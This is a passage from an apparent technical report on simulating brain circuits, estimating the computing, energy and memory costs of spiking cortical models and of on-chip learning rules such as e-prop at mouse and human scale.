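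In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed an embodied version. A body makes the behaviour much easier to see, but it also makes the brain model's contribution harder to judge. If a separate program already coordinates the legs, the brain model may only have to signal when to walk and in which direction. A good test would be to scramble the brain model's wiring, keep the body and its control program the same, and see which behaviours remain. Even if all of them depended on the wiring, the demonstration would show that the fly's connections already encode useful behaviour, but not that the model can learn any.

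The fly model, built from measured wiring, produces feeding with no training, whereas the mouse visual cortex model performed at chance until backpropagation changed its weights. One reason is that evolution has built feeding into the fly's wiring, while nothing in a mouse's genes prepares it to name digits. Another is that the fly model uses the actual connections of one animal, while the cortex model's connections are drawn from average probabilities. A generic cortex would be in the same position as the mouse model, so its wiring alone would be unlikely to produce useful behaviour.

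Some fly models do change their parameters, though the teaching again comes from outside. heise online's *Brain research* describes a model of the fly's visual system from the Janelia Research Campus and the University of Tübingen. The researchers had a map of every connection but didn't know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they assumed that the system's job was to detect motion and used deep learning to find properties that would let it do so. This worked well for filling in missing measurements, and the same approach might help the builders of a generic cortex. It doesn't explain how a fly, or a cortex, could learn such properties for itself.

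### The distance to general ability

The most convincing self-taught circuit with a documented result on a behavioural task is the model from Granger, Miller and their colleagues, which learned to sort dot patterns into two categories. The word-learning model has more cortical areas, and Axon may have learned harder tasks, but neither has a score that would rank it higher.

Researchers have got much further by giving up either the realistic anatomy or the self-teaching. A realistic model of visual cortex learned five small tasks at once when trained with backpropagation, and an abstract network trained with predictive coding came close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. No published model comes close to combining these two results, and one that did would still only be good at recognising pictures. A general learner would also have to learn new tasks one after another without losing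 the old ones, remember events for years, and use what it knows to plan and to understand language.

Most of the visual cortex model's trials also lasted only 600 milliseconds, partly because longer ones would not fit in the computer's memory. Chen and colleagues expect that connecting the model to models of higher areas will improve its short memory and its limited ability to combine distant parts of an image. That is plausible, but adding areas would also put more synapses between a mistake and its cause, and local learning rules have had the most trouble when many synapses separate the two.

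Chen and colleagues' five tasks would make a good next test. An experimenter could start their circuit from random weights, let the synapses change only by local rules, and read the answers from the same small groups of neurons in layer 5. The circuit scores 53.7 per cent on these tasks when it is frozen and only the output units are trained, and 94.3 per cent when it is trained with backpropagation. If local rules brought the score close to 94.3, that would be the first good evidence that cortical anatomy and local learning rules work well together. If the score stayed near 53.7, there would be little point in simulating a larger cortex with the same rules.

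## What it costs to simulate cortical activity

Before a simulated cortex can learn anything, a computer has to work out its activity, including the voltage of every neuron and the arrival of every spike. The most careful measurements of how much computing this takes are for the Potjans–Diesmann circuit, whose weights never change. They give a baseline for larger and more realistic models.

### One time step

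Most simulators advance the whole network in small steps. For this circuit, a step usually covers 0.1 milliseconds of biological time. The program first updates each neuron's voltage. If the input current I stays constant during a step of length Δt, the leaky integrate-and-fire equation has an exact solution:

V(t + Δt) = V₀ + a[V(t) − V₀] + (1 − a)RI, where a = exp(−Δt/τ).

The circuit's time constant is 10 milliseconds, so a is 0.990, and the program needs to calculate it only once. In one step, a neuron at −60 millivolts with no input moves to −60.05, toward its resting value of −65. The update takes only a few multiplications and additions, plus a few more to track the fading input current.

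The program then checks which voltages have crossed the threshold and records a spike for each. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) divides a step into four phases: updating the neurons, sorting the new spikes into buffers, sending the buffers between computers, and delivering the spikes. To deliver a spike, the program looks up the firing neuron's list of synapses. For each synapse, it adds the weight to the receiving neuron's input, to take effect after that connection's delay.

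A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. In ten seconds of biological time, the circuit produces about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events, according to Senk and colleagues. So in an average step, only about 25 of the 77,169 neurons fire, but their spikes reach about 96,000 synapses.

To simulate one second of biological time, the program makes about 770 million neuron updates and 960 million spike deliveries. The deliveries are harder to do quickly. The program can store the neurons in order and update them in sequence, but a spike's targets are scattered across memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

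Handling spikes more efficiently can therefore save a lot of time without changing the neurons. Vogelsang and colleagues compared versions 3.5 and 3.8 of NEST, a widely used simulator, on the same supercomputer. Version 3.8 simulated the circuit in 60 per cent less time. It spent 76 per cent less time sorting spikes and 45 per cent less delivering them.

Engineers compare systems on two measures. The real-time factor is

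q = computing time / biological time simulated,

so a system with q = 2 takes two seconds to simulate one second of activity, and one with q = 0.5 takes half a second. The energy per synaptic event is the electricity that the system draws from the wall during the simulation, divided by the number of synaptic events. Neither measure includes the time or energy needed to build the network before the simulation starts.

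### How fast one square millimetre runs

When Potjans and Diesmann introduced their circuit, a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. Research groups then began competing to run it faster. The table gives some of the main results that Senk and colleagues collected, with energy in microjoules (millionths of a joule). An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task.

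| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (µJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 computers with ordinary processors | 2.47 | 9.94 |
| 2018 | One graphics card (Tesla V100) | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, built for spiking networks | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | One graphics card (Titan RTX) | 0.70 | – |
| 2022 | Two computers with ordinary processors | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes (IBM INC-3000) | 0.25 | 0.28 |
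| 2023 | One graphics card (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards (neuroAIx) | 0.05 | 0.048 |

In 2018, ordinary processors simulated cortical activity about 2.5 times slower than real time. In 2023, neuroAIx ran 20 times faster than real time and used about 1/200 as much energy per event as those processors. No full-size simulation published since then appears to be faster.

BrainScaleS, which imitates neurons with analogue electronics, runs 10,000 times faster than biological real time and uses at most 0.012 microjoules per event. But it can hold only a reduced version of the circuit, because its wafer has room for 43 million synapses and the full circuit has about 299 million.

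neuroAIx is five times faster than the RTX 4090, even though its chips are made with an older manufacturing process, rated at 28 nanometres compared with 5. Halving that number should fit about four times as many transistors on a chip, and ordinary processors and graphics cards have sped up roughly as this would predict. By that standard, neuroAIx should be far slower than the RTX 4090. But its designers fitted the hardware to the problem. The boards read synapses from memory without going through a processor, and extra links between distant boards shorten the route each spike takes.

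Senk and colleagues think special hardware could plausibly reach 100 times natural speed with newer chips. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step would have to finish in one microsecond, which would be much harder on conventional hardware. An older high-speed network link takes about five microseconds to pass a message, and a modern one takes half a microsecond. Graphics cards also lose time starting each piece of work. GeNN, one of the fastest programs, starts four pieces per step, and each takes at least about 2.5 microseconds to start, which limits the program to roughly ten times natural speed.

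Some of these systems also take advantage of the fixed weights. The IBM machine saves a great deal of memory by regenerating its synapses from random seeds whenever it has to deliver a spike, instead of storing them.

### From one square millimetre to a whole cortex

A simple multiplication gives a first estimate for the human cortex. One square millimetre has 9.6 × 10⁸ synaptic events per biological second. At neuroAIx's 0.048 microjoules each, they use about 46 joules. The human cortex has an area of roughly 200,000 square millimetres, so simulating all of it in real time would take

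46 × 200,000 ≈ 9.2 million watts,

or about 9 megawatts. The brain runs on about 20 watts.

The estimate assumes that each neuroAIx cluster is always busy. A cluster uses about 920 watts while simulating one patch at 20 times natural speed, so it would average 46 watts per patch only if it simulated 20 patches in turn. The whole cortex would then need 10,000 clusters, or 350,000 FPGA boards. The same calculation for RTX 4090 graphics cards gives about 54,000 cards and 14 megawatts.

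The power needed to simulate the cortex has fallen quickly. With 2018 processors, a simulation would have needed 1.9 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. The newer figure of nine megawatts is an ordinary load for a data centre.

The brain is still about 460,000 times more efficient. Even if all of its 20 watts went to synaptic events in the cortex, each event would use only about 10⁻¹³ joules. That is within the range Senk and colleagues cite for biology (0.19 × 10⁻¹³ to 7.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules).

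The 9-megawatt figure leaves out the connections between patches, because the circuit replaces their input with a steady background current that takes almost no computation. Delivering that input as individual spikes would more than double the number of events, and many of the spikes would have to travel between machines.

In practice, linked patches run much more slowly. One model joins adapted versions of the circuit to represent 32 areas of a macaque's visual system, and Senk and colleagues say it runs far slower than real time. Vogelsang and colleagues found that NEST's newer version completed this model 37 per cent faster. They also found that communication became a greater obstacle relative to delivery as they spread larger simulations over more computers.

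The amount of computation also depends on the firing rate. Neurons in the circuit fire 3.2 times a second on average, so if human neurons averaged one spike a second, the simulation would have about two-thirds fewer events to deliver. The estimate also assumes the simplest kind of spiking neuron, and a more realistic one can take thousands of times as much computation.

### The price of more detailed neurons

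Instead of declaring a spike at a fixed threshold, the Hodgkin–Huxley model produces it from the flow of charged atoms through channels in the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

Here C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents carried by sodium, by potassium and by a general leak. Each g is the largest conductance that kind of channel can provide, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows an equation of its own, such as

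dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m,

where α and β are the rates at which the gates open and close. The program has to calculate four changing quantities instead of one. The rates also depend on voltage, usually through exponential functions, so the program can't reuse a single constant as it can in the simpler model.

A multi-compartment neuron model applies such equations to several sections of the cell. The voltage equation for each section also includes a term g_c(V′ − V) for every neighbouring section, where V′ is the neighbour's voltage and g_c measures how easily current flows between the two. The branches can then have different voltages, which is necessary in any theory where dendrites compute errors.

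Zanichelli and colleagues give typical costs for the simpler models. The table applies them to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The rows for models with several compartments assume 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, and none of the figures include the cost of simulating synapses.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Human brain in real time (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
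| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | A few hundred to over 1,000 | About 10¹⁷ at the upper end |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | About 5,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 200 compartments | About 200,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The Izhikevich model, a popular compromise, adds one slow recovery variable to the voltage, which lets it reproduce bursts and many other firing patterns. It needs only 10 to 40 operations per millisecond with coarse time steps, but its behaviour can change with the size of the step. Making it accurate can take hundreds or thousands of operations, as many as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, so a simpler equation doesn't always save computation.

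### A mouse cortex in fine detail

In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated a whole mouse cortex with multi-compartment neurons on Fugaku, one of the world's largest supercomputers. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how the team built the model's 86 connected regions from the institute's databases of cell types and long-range wiring.

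Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of biological activity took no more than 32 seconds. Simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

The simulation also shows how much energy detailed neuron models can require. Fugaku draws up to about 30 megawatts, so simulating each biological second may have used nearly a billion joules. At neuroAIx's energy per event, simulating a patch of the Potjans–Diesmann circuit with the same number of neurons would use about 5,400 joules per biological second. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, since neuroAIx is built for simple neurons and Fugaku is a general-purpose machine, but much of it comes from the hundreds of compartments in each detailed neuron.

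Even so, the neurons lack a feature that may be important for learning. According to the *Publication* page of Neulite, the project that wrote the simulator, they use the "perisomatic" model, which has active ion channels only in the cell body and leaves the dendrites passive. Passive dendrites can't generate the plateau potentials that trigger behavioural-timescale plasticity or the bursts that may carry error signals. Even a model with hundreds of compartments therefore can't test these theories if its dendrites are passive.

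The simulation also lacks plasticity and neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. Arkhipov says Fugaku could hold a model the size of a macaque's whole brain, about 6 billion neurons, but stresses that making such a model biologically realistic would take far more experimental data.

### Simulating as many neurons as a human brain

Simulations with simpler neurons have already reached human scale. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) cites a run on Japan's K computer with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, which took 2,482 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. On the Fugaku supercomputer, a simulator called MONET later ran 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses representing the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum, according to RIKEN, the research institute that helped develop the machine.

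The Fudan University model was the first of these to reach the human brain's 86 billion neurons. It used 14,012 graphics processors and ran at 1/120th of natural speed, about 20 times faster than the K computer run, although it had over four times as many synapses (47.8 trillion). It had about 560 synapses per neuron, compared with nearly 3,900 in the Potjans–Diesmann circuit. Some of that difference is realistic, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with few inputs.

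In the largest run so far, in September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex, and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of the brain and the strength of the connections between blocks. They modeled each block as a layered circuit of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

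This is close to how someone would build a generic cortex, except that the synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. They compared the model's resting activity under normal and epileptic conditions, but the model performs no task.

Feng and colleagues also report no real-time factor, so their run can't be ranked with the others for speed. But it shows that simulations of this kind can grow without slowing down much if the computer grows too. As they enlarged the simulation and the computer together, from 144 computing nodes to 18,432, the calculation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds throughout, although communication added slightly more time at the larger sizes.

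Speeding up a model of fixed size by adding nodes is harder. Going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes made the whole-brain model about 3.8 times faster, close to the ideal fourfold speedup. A model of half the brain scaled well up to 9,216 nodes, but its efficiency fell to 71 per cent at 18,432 because each node had too little calculation to fill the time it spent waiting for messages.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

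Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulating a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed this range by examining two cases. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and synapses that weaken or strengthen briefly with use. They conclude that even the detailed case would be within reach of a cluster like xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100 chips could in theory provide about 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

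Most of that computation would go on synapses. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ of them. If a program updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, and each update took ten operations, the synapses would need

10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The five-compartment neurons would need about 4 × 10¹⁷, or only 4 per cent of the total.

Nearly all those synapse updates are unnecessary, because a typical synapse receives only a few spikes a second and changes predictably between them. An event-driven program updates each synapse only when a spike arrives, when it calculates how the synapse has changed since the previous spike.

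Suppose a spike uses up half of a synapse's available transmitter, and the missing part shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 800 milliseconds. If the next spike comes 300 milliseconds later, the missing share is

0.5 × exp(−300/800) = 0.34,

so the synapse has 66 per cent of its transmitter available. A program that updated the synapse at every step would need 3,000 updates to reach the same answer.

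If the currents from a group of a neuron's synapses all fade at the same rate, the program can also keep one running total for the group and add to it when a spike arrives, instead of tracking each synapse's current separately. NEST simulates the Potjans–Diesmann circuit this way, so the benchmark's figure per synaptic event already includes the saving. Updating all 299 million synapses at every step would take about 3,000 times as many synapse updates as updating them only when spikes arrive.

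If neurons fire three times a second, event-driven updating would reduce the computation needed to simulate the human brain's synapses from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the whole simulation would need between 3 × 10¹⁵ and 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well over a thousand times less than before.

With five-compartment neurons, the reduction is much smaller, only about 25-fold. Their voltages change continuously, so the program must still update them at every step, which would take 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a reduction of several orders of magnitude even in this case, but that would require the synapses to account for far more than 96 per cent of the original computation. If each synapse update took 100 operations instead of ten, the total would fall about 200-fold.

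The method also works less well when neurons fire often, because keeping track of many events takes time. This matters for specialized hardware, which often relies on most neurons being silent. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that Intel's Loihi 2 chips ran a fruit fly brain about 3 to 350 times faster than Brian 2, a conventional simulator. The paper suggests that combining conventional and specialized hardware might suit brains with some very active regions.

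### Why memory and communication set the limit

With event-driven updating, simulating a human cortex of simple neurons takes surprisingly little arithmetic. Two hundred thousand copies of the Potjans–Diesmann circuit would produce 1.9 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. If each event takes five operations and each neuron takes another 40 per millisecond, the total is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which two H100 chips could in theory supply.

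Those chips couldn't hold the copies' roughly 60 trillion synapses, however. If a program needed ten bytes to store each synapse's target, weight and delay, the synapses would take up 600 terabytes, or the memory of about 7,500 H100s. By this rough count, a builder would have to buy thousands of times more arithmetic capacity than the model uses to get enough fast memory.

Synapse capacity also limits specialised hardware. Hala Point, a machine built from Loihi 2 chips, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is enough neurons for about 15,000 square millimetres of the Potjans–Diesmann circuit, but enough synapses for only about 430.

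The largest simulations use only a small fraction of their machines' capacity for arithmetic. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 18,432 LineShine nodes, about 1 per cent of their combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. The mouse cortex model reached an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on Fugaku, less than 2 per cent of the machine's score on a standard test. Such low figures are typical of programs that have to fetch scattered data and do very little arithmetic on each item.

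New chips don't automatically fix this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has grown about threefold, memory read speed 1.6-fold and the capacity of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, after ten years computing would be about 240 times faster, memory about 10 times faster and links about 5 times faster.

Spikes use LineShine's links inefficiently because they produce very small messages. In CerebroSim, messages average 357 bytes, and each process has to send them to about 19,000 others. The links work efficiently only with messages of several kilobytes. Feng and colleagues estimate that sending the small messages separately would use 4.4 per cent of a link's capacity.

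CerebroSim takes advantage of the time a signal takes to travel along an axon. The average delay between its processes is about 76 time steps, so it doesn't have to deliver most spikes immediately. It can bundle spikes going the same way and send them while the processors calculate the next steps. This made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as one that used standard communication methods.

Feng and colleagues also reduced memory use. A program normally keeps an index entry for every neuron that might send a spike to a given process. Leaving out neurons with no targets in that process cut total memory use to 65 per cent of the original in a test on part of the brain. Regenerating each synapse from a random seed, as the IBM machine does, cut it to 22 per cent and added very little running time. That saving disappears once the synapses learn, because the program can't regenerate a changed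 weight from its seed and has to store it.

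## What learning adds to the cost

A benchmark run of the Potjans–Diesmann circuit can save memory by regenerating its synapses from random seeds or, as Senk and colleagues note, by using a single weight for each population. Neither shortcut works once the circuit learns, because each synapse's weight then depends on the past activity at that synapse.

The benchmark doesn't require a simulator that can store changing weights, so its record times are weak evidence of how fast a learning circuit would run. Senk and colleagues expect this circuit to run more slowly with long-term plasticity. They add that even the best current simulators can't be used to study processes as slow as this plasticity in larger models.

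### Event-driven e-prop, step by step

Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues added a version of e-prop to the NEST simulator that changes a weight only when a spike reaches the synapse. This is harder than tracking a synapse's supply of transmitter, which the program can update for the whole gap between two spikes with one exponential. The weight change in e-prop also depends on what the receiving neuron was doing during the gap, so the program has to keep a record of that activity.

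That record belongs to the receiving neuron, and all its incoming synapses share it. At every one-millisecond step, the program adds an entry with the neuron's value of ψ, which is largest when its voltage is near threshold, and the learning signal M that has reached the neuron. The entry also includes a correction that keeps the neuron near a target firing rate. Each synapse itself needs to store only its weight, the times of recent spikes and a few running traces.

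When the next spike arrives, the program fetches the entries added since the previous spike and goes through them in order. At each entry, it reduces the trace of earlier spikes slightly, multiplies it by ψ to get the eligibility trace, multiplies that by M and adds the result to a total. After the last entry, it uses the total to change the weight. The change can wait until the spike arrives because a weight has no effect between spikes.

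One version of the program closely follows the original e-prop. It computes the change in a synapse's weight once per training example, at the first spike after the example ends. A more biologically realistic version updates the weight at every spike, so examples can differ in length and the updates don't need a central clock.

To allow for transmission delays, the program pairs each learning signal with the eligibility trace from a time D earlier, where D is the length of the round trip to the output and back:

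Δw = −η Σₜ M(t) e(t − D),

where M(t) is the signal arriving at time t. If D is 10 milliseconds, a signal that arrives at 110 milliseconds changes the weight according to the trace at 100. The program can rebuild that trace from stored spike times, which take up less memory than a full copy of the trace at every step.

The neuron's record would grow without limit if nothing cleared it, so the program counts how many synapses were last updated at each moment and deletes the entries that every synapse has used. But a synapse from a silent neuron never uses its entries, which prevents this rule from deleting them. The biological version stops counting a set time after each spike, when the trace has mostly faded, so it can delete some entries that no synapse has used.

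Even so, the records can take up a lot of memory. NEST's *Flush event mechanism for triggering synaptic plasticity computations to reduce memory usage* reports that a run on just 110 images of digits grew to 41 gigabytes. To limit this, a neuron that has been silent too long sends its synapses a "flush event", which makes them compute their overdue updates without a real spike. This kept memory use below about 18 gigabytes.

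Going through the record also takes arithmetic. Suppose the program stops 100 milliseconds after each spike and needs ten operations per entry. Each spike then takes about 1,000 operations at each synapse, compared with perhaps five when the weights are fixed. Simulating a human cortex made of Potjans–Diesmann circuits in real time would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of ordinary arithmetic (its much higher headline figure is for multiplying matrices), so the simulation would need nearly 3,000 of them running at full speed. Simpler rules need less computation. In Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues' tests, networks with fixed weights ran fastest, spike-timing-dependent plasticity was slower, and e-prop was slower still.

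### An easy task and a large network

The program has learned a real but small task, which is to classify the handwritten digits in Neuromorphic MNIST, or N-MNIST. To make this dataset, a camera made three quick movements in front of each standard MNIST digit and recorded a spike whenever a pixel got brighter or darker. NEST's *Tutorial on learning N-MNIST classification with e-prop* uses 150 recurrent neurons and ten output neurons. Each image lasts 300 milliseconds, and the learning signal is on for only the last ten milliseconds.

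The tutorial recommends about 20,000 training images, or 100 minutes of biological time, with an option to stop once the error falls below 7 per cent. This is an easy target, since a simple linear classifier gets about 8 per cent of ordinary MNIST digits wrong. The network also makes little use of recurrence, with only about 220 connections among its 150 recurrent neurons, or 1 per cent of those possible.

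The run with 2 million neurons was a different experiment, which simulated 20 seconds of biological time. Each neuron had 10,000 incoming recurrent synapses, so about 20 billion synapses in the network could change. The computing time stayed nearly constant when Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues enlarged the network and the computer together, which is good evidence that the bookkeeping can work at this size.

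The timing comparison doesn't show that a network of this size can learn, because its neurons ignored their inputs and fired five times a second however the weights changed. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues chose this to keep runaway activity from spoiling the comparison, but a working cortex would have to prevent runaway activity by itself. The network that learned digits had about 13,000 times fewer neurons than this one.

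### Memory

Allowing 16 bytes for each synapse's target, weight, delay and short-term state, one square millimetre of the Potjans–Diesmann circuit takes up

300 million × 16 bytes = 4.8 gigabytes.

Plasticity might add four numbers of four bytes each to every synapse, such as an eligibility trace, a calcium level, the time of the last update and a slower, consolidated copy of the weight. That would bring the total to 32 bytes per synapse and 9.6 gigabytes per square millimetre, which still fits on one graphics card. Across the human cortex's 200,000 square millimetres, memory would grow from 0.96 to 1.92 petabytes, and storing it would take 24,000 H100s instead of 12,000.

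These figures cover only local synapses. The circuit uses a steady background current in place of input synapses from the rest of the brain, which would add roughly half as many again. Those synapses would have to learn too, and including them brings the total to about 2.9 petabytes.

The program also needs memory for the neurons' records. Storing three eight-byte numbers per neuron every millisecond takes 24 kilobytes per neuron for each second of history, or 1.9 gigabytes per square millimetre of cortex. If the program had to keep ten seconds of history because of quiet synapses, the records would take up nearly twice as much memory as the synapses.

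A real system comes close to 32 bytes. In 2022 Amirhossein Rostami and colleagues trained a network with e-prop on a prototype of SpiNNaker 2, a chip built for spiking networks. Training needed 680 kilobytes for 25,000 weights, or about 27 bytes per weight. But the extra memory depends on the rule. ReckOn, a small chip that Charlotte Frenkel and Giacomo Indiveri presented the same year, learns with a simplified e-prop and needs only 0.8 per cent more memory than it would without learning. Its neurons are so simple that the chip can rebuild the traces from values stored at each neuron. A rule with consolidation couldn't save memory this way, because each synapse would need its own long-term record.

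Learning also increases memory traffic. When a spike reaches a fixed synapse, the processor reads 16 bytes. If the synapse learns, the processor reads 32 bytes and writes 32 back. At 1.9 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second across the human cortex, learning would raise the traffic of a real-time simulation from 3 to 12 petabytes a second.

### Twenty years of experience

A simulated cortex that learns as people do may need as much experience as they do. Twenty years of experience would take one year at the speed of neuroAIx, which runs 20 times faster than real time, and 640 years at the speed of the detailed mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, which runs 32 times slower than real time. Neither model's synapses learn, and adding learning would make both times longer.

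Running the simulation faster doesn't by itself save energy. At neuroAIx's energy per synaptic event, simulating twenty biological years of a human cortex would use about 1.6 terawatt-hours, whether the run took one year or twenty. A one-year run would draw about 184 megawatts throughout.

Twenty years may be more than necessary. Five-year-olds can talk, plan and recognise thousands of things, and five years would take three months to simulate at 20 times life speed. Mice are adult at about two months, which would take three days at the same speed. A mouse-sized cortex would therefore need much less computation to test whether the learning rules keep working from birth to adulthood.

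### Why copies can't simply share the work

The obvious way to save time is to run twenty copies for one year each and combine what they learn. Artificial networks train in much the same way. Each copy processes different examples with the same weights, and the computer averages the resulting weight changes before applying them to every copy. The original e-prop program also did this, with one copy of the network for each example in a batch.

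Averaging makes each step more reliable, but the steps still have to follow one another. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off with a simple formula. With B examples per batch, training takes about

S = S₀(1 + B₀/B)

steps, where S₀ is the smallest possible number and B₀ depends on the task. If B₀ is 100, going from one copy to 100 cuts the number of steps fiftyfold, from 101S₀ to 2S₀. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 only halves it again. Copies could therefore save a great deal of time on whatever the cortex learns through many small, noisy changes, such as how to detect edges. They would help less where each lesson depends on an earlier one. Twenty children who have each lived for one year don't add up to a twenty-year-old.

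The copies also have to combine their weights often, before they drift too far apart to average. Suppose a chain of two connections multiplies its input by both weights. One copy might learn weights of 1 and 1, and another −1 and −1. Both pairs give the right output, but averaging them gives 0 and 0, which produces no output. Engineers can average artificial networks when the copies share a starting point and haven't drifted far apart. For a human-sized cortex, each copy would have to send about 240 terabytes of weights at every merge, which a large cluster could probably manage in seconds.

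Learning from single events is a more basic difficulty. Suppose one of 100 copies finds a battery charger, and a single plateau potential changes the synapses that record where it is. Averaging the changes across all the copies would leave 1 per cent of that one. Adding the changes would preserve it, but would also make anything that all the copies learned 100 times too strong. A builder could keep such memories in a separate store for each copy and merge only the slow weights, but nobody has shown that this works in a cortical circuit.

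Copies would still be useful for trying different learning rules. But Senk and colleagues point out that even for this, running many simulations at once often doesn't help, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next.

### Why batches suit the circuit badly

Besides averaging out noise in AI training, batches let a graphics processor load a weight from memory once and use it for every example, so it spends more of its time calculating. A spiking circuit offers little chance to do this because so few neurons fire in each step. If 32 copies of the Potjans–Diesmann circuit receive different input and fire independently, a neuron that fires in one copy has only about a 1 per cent chance of firing in at least one other during the same step, so the processor would have to load nearly every weight separately.

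Each copy also needs its own traces. If 16 of a synapse's 32 bytes can be shared and the rest can't, a batch of 32 copies needs 16 + 32 × 16 = 528 bytes per synapse. If every spike changes a weight, as in the biological version of e-prop, the copies' weights diverge almost immediately.

Without batches, ordinary hardware wastes much of its capacity. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured several methods that learn from one image at a time. The methods differed about a hundredfold in arithmetic per image but by no more than a factor of 1.7 in time on a small graphics processor, because starting each piece of work took longer than doing it. Halving the precision of the numbers didn't speed up any method.

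### Learning on the chip

Chips that keep memory next to the processing circuits are better suited to this kind of learning. The table shows what some of them have done.

| Chip | Rule | Size | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Three-factor rule | 384,000 changeable synapses | 0.05 millijoules per image |
| SpiNNaker 2 (prototype) | E-prop | 25,000 weights | About 1/12 of a V100 graphics card's (estimate) |
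| BrainScaleS-2 (prototype) | Spike timing gated by reward | 32 neurons | About 1/1,000 of a software simulation's |
| ReckOn | Simplified e-prop | 256 neurons | Under 150 microwatts while training |

Loihi 2 has a built-in learning engine, which can use only values available at the synapse. SpiNNaker 2 has ordinary programmable processors, so it can run almost any rule that fits in its memory. BrainScaleS-2 combines analogue neurons with small digital processors that adjust the weights. A full chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses and runs 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. The BrainScaleS-2 result in the table comes from an earlier prototype, which Timo Wunderlich and colleagues taught in 2019 to play a simplified version of the video game Pong.

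Hajizada and colleagues' result, which they updated in October 2026, is the most recent and the best measured. Their network learned to recognise 40 kinds of object from video. Each of up to 300 neurons stores an example of an object in its 1,280 input weights, and the neuron whose example best matches a new image gives the answer. The full learning rule for that neuron is

Δw = η(Mx − yw),

where M is 1 after a right answer and −1 after a wrong one, and y measures how well the image matched. The second term keeps the weights from growing. An earlier version of the method did this by rescaling all the neuron's weights together, which Loihi 2's learning engine can't do because it works on one synapse at a time.

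The chip took 0.33 milliseconds to classify each image and learn from it. A small graphics processor running essentially the same method took about four times as long and used 183 times as much energy. After 25 rounds of training, the chip's accuracy was 90.0 per cent, compared with 96.2 per cent for the best conventional method.

This is far from a cortex that learns. The version on the chip never adjusts an example after storing it. With w at 0 and η and M at 1, the formula copies the image's features into the weights, and after a mistake the network stores another example in an unused neuron. The features come from a conventional image network whose weights never change. The table excludes the energy used to run that network on the graphics processor, which is at least 6.7 millijoules per image, over 100 times the energy the table lists.

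Only one neuron learned from each image in the experiment, but the chip's learning engine still read all 384,000 synapses, so restricting learning to that neuron saved no time. Running the engine once per image instead of at each of 20 steps made the whole process 5.6 times faster. A simulated cortex would need an engine that can skip synapses when the receiving neuron isn't learning.

According to Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues, most other hardware versions of e-prop have had between a few hundred and a few thousand neurons, far fewer than a square millimetre of cortex, and none has exactly reproduced the original results.

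### A specification for an efficient learner

The table estimates what a learning system built from the Potjans–Diesmann circuit would need to run at 20 times biological speed. The estimates assume 32 bytes per synapse, plus 64 bytes of traffic and 1,000 operations per synaptic event. They leave out long-range synapses, which would increase the memory by about half.

| | One square millimetre | Mouse-sized cortex | Human-sized cortex |
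|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 77,000 | 9 million | 15 billion |
| Changeable synapses | 300 million | 35 billion | 60 trillion |
| Memory | 9.6 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes | 1.9 petabytes |
| Memory traffic per second | 1.2 terabytes | 140 terabytes | 250 petabytes |
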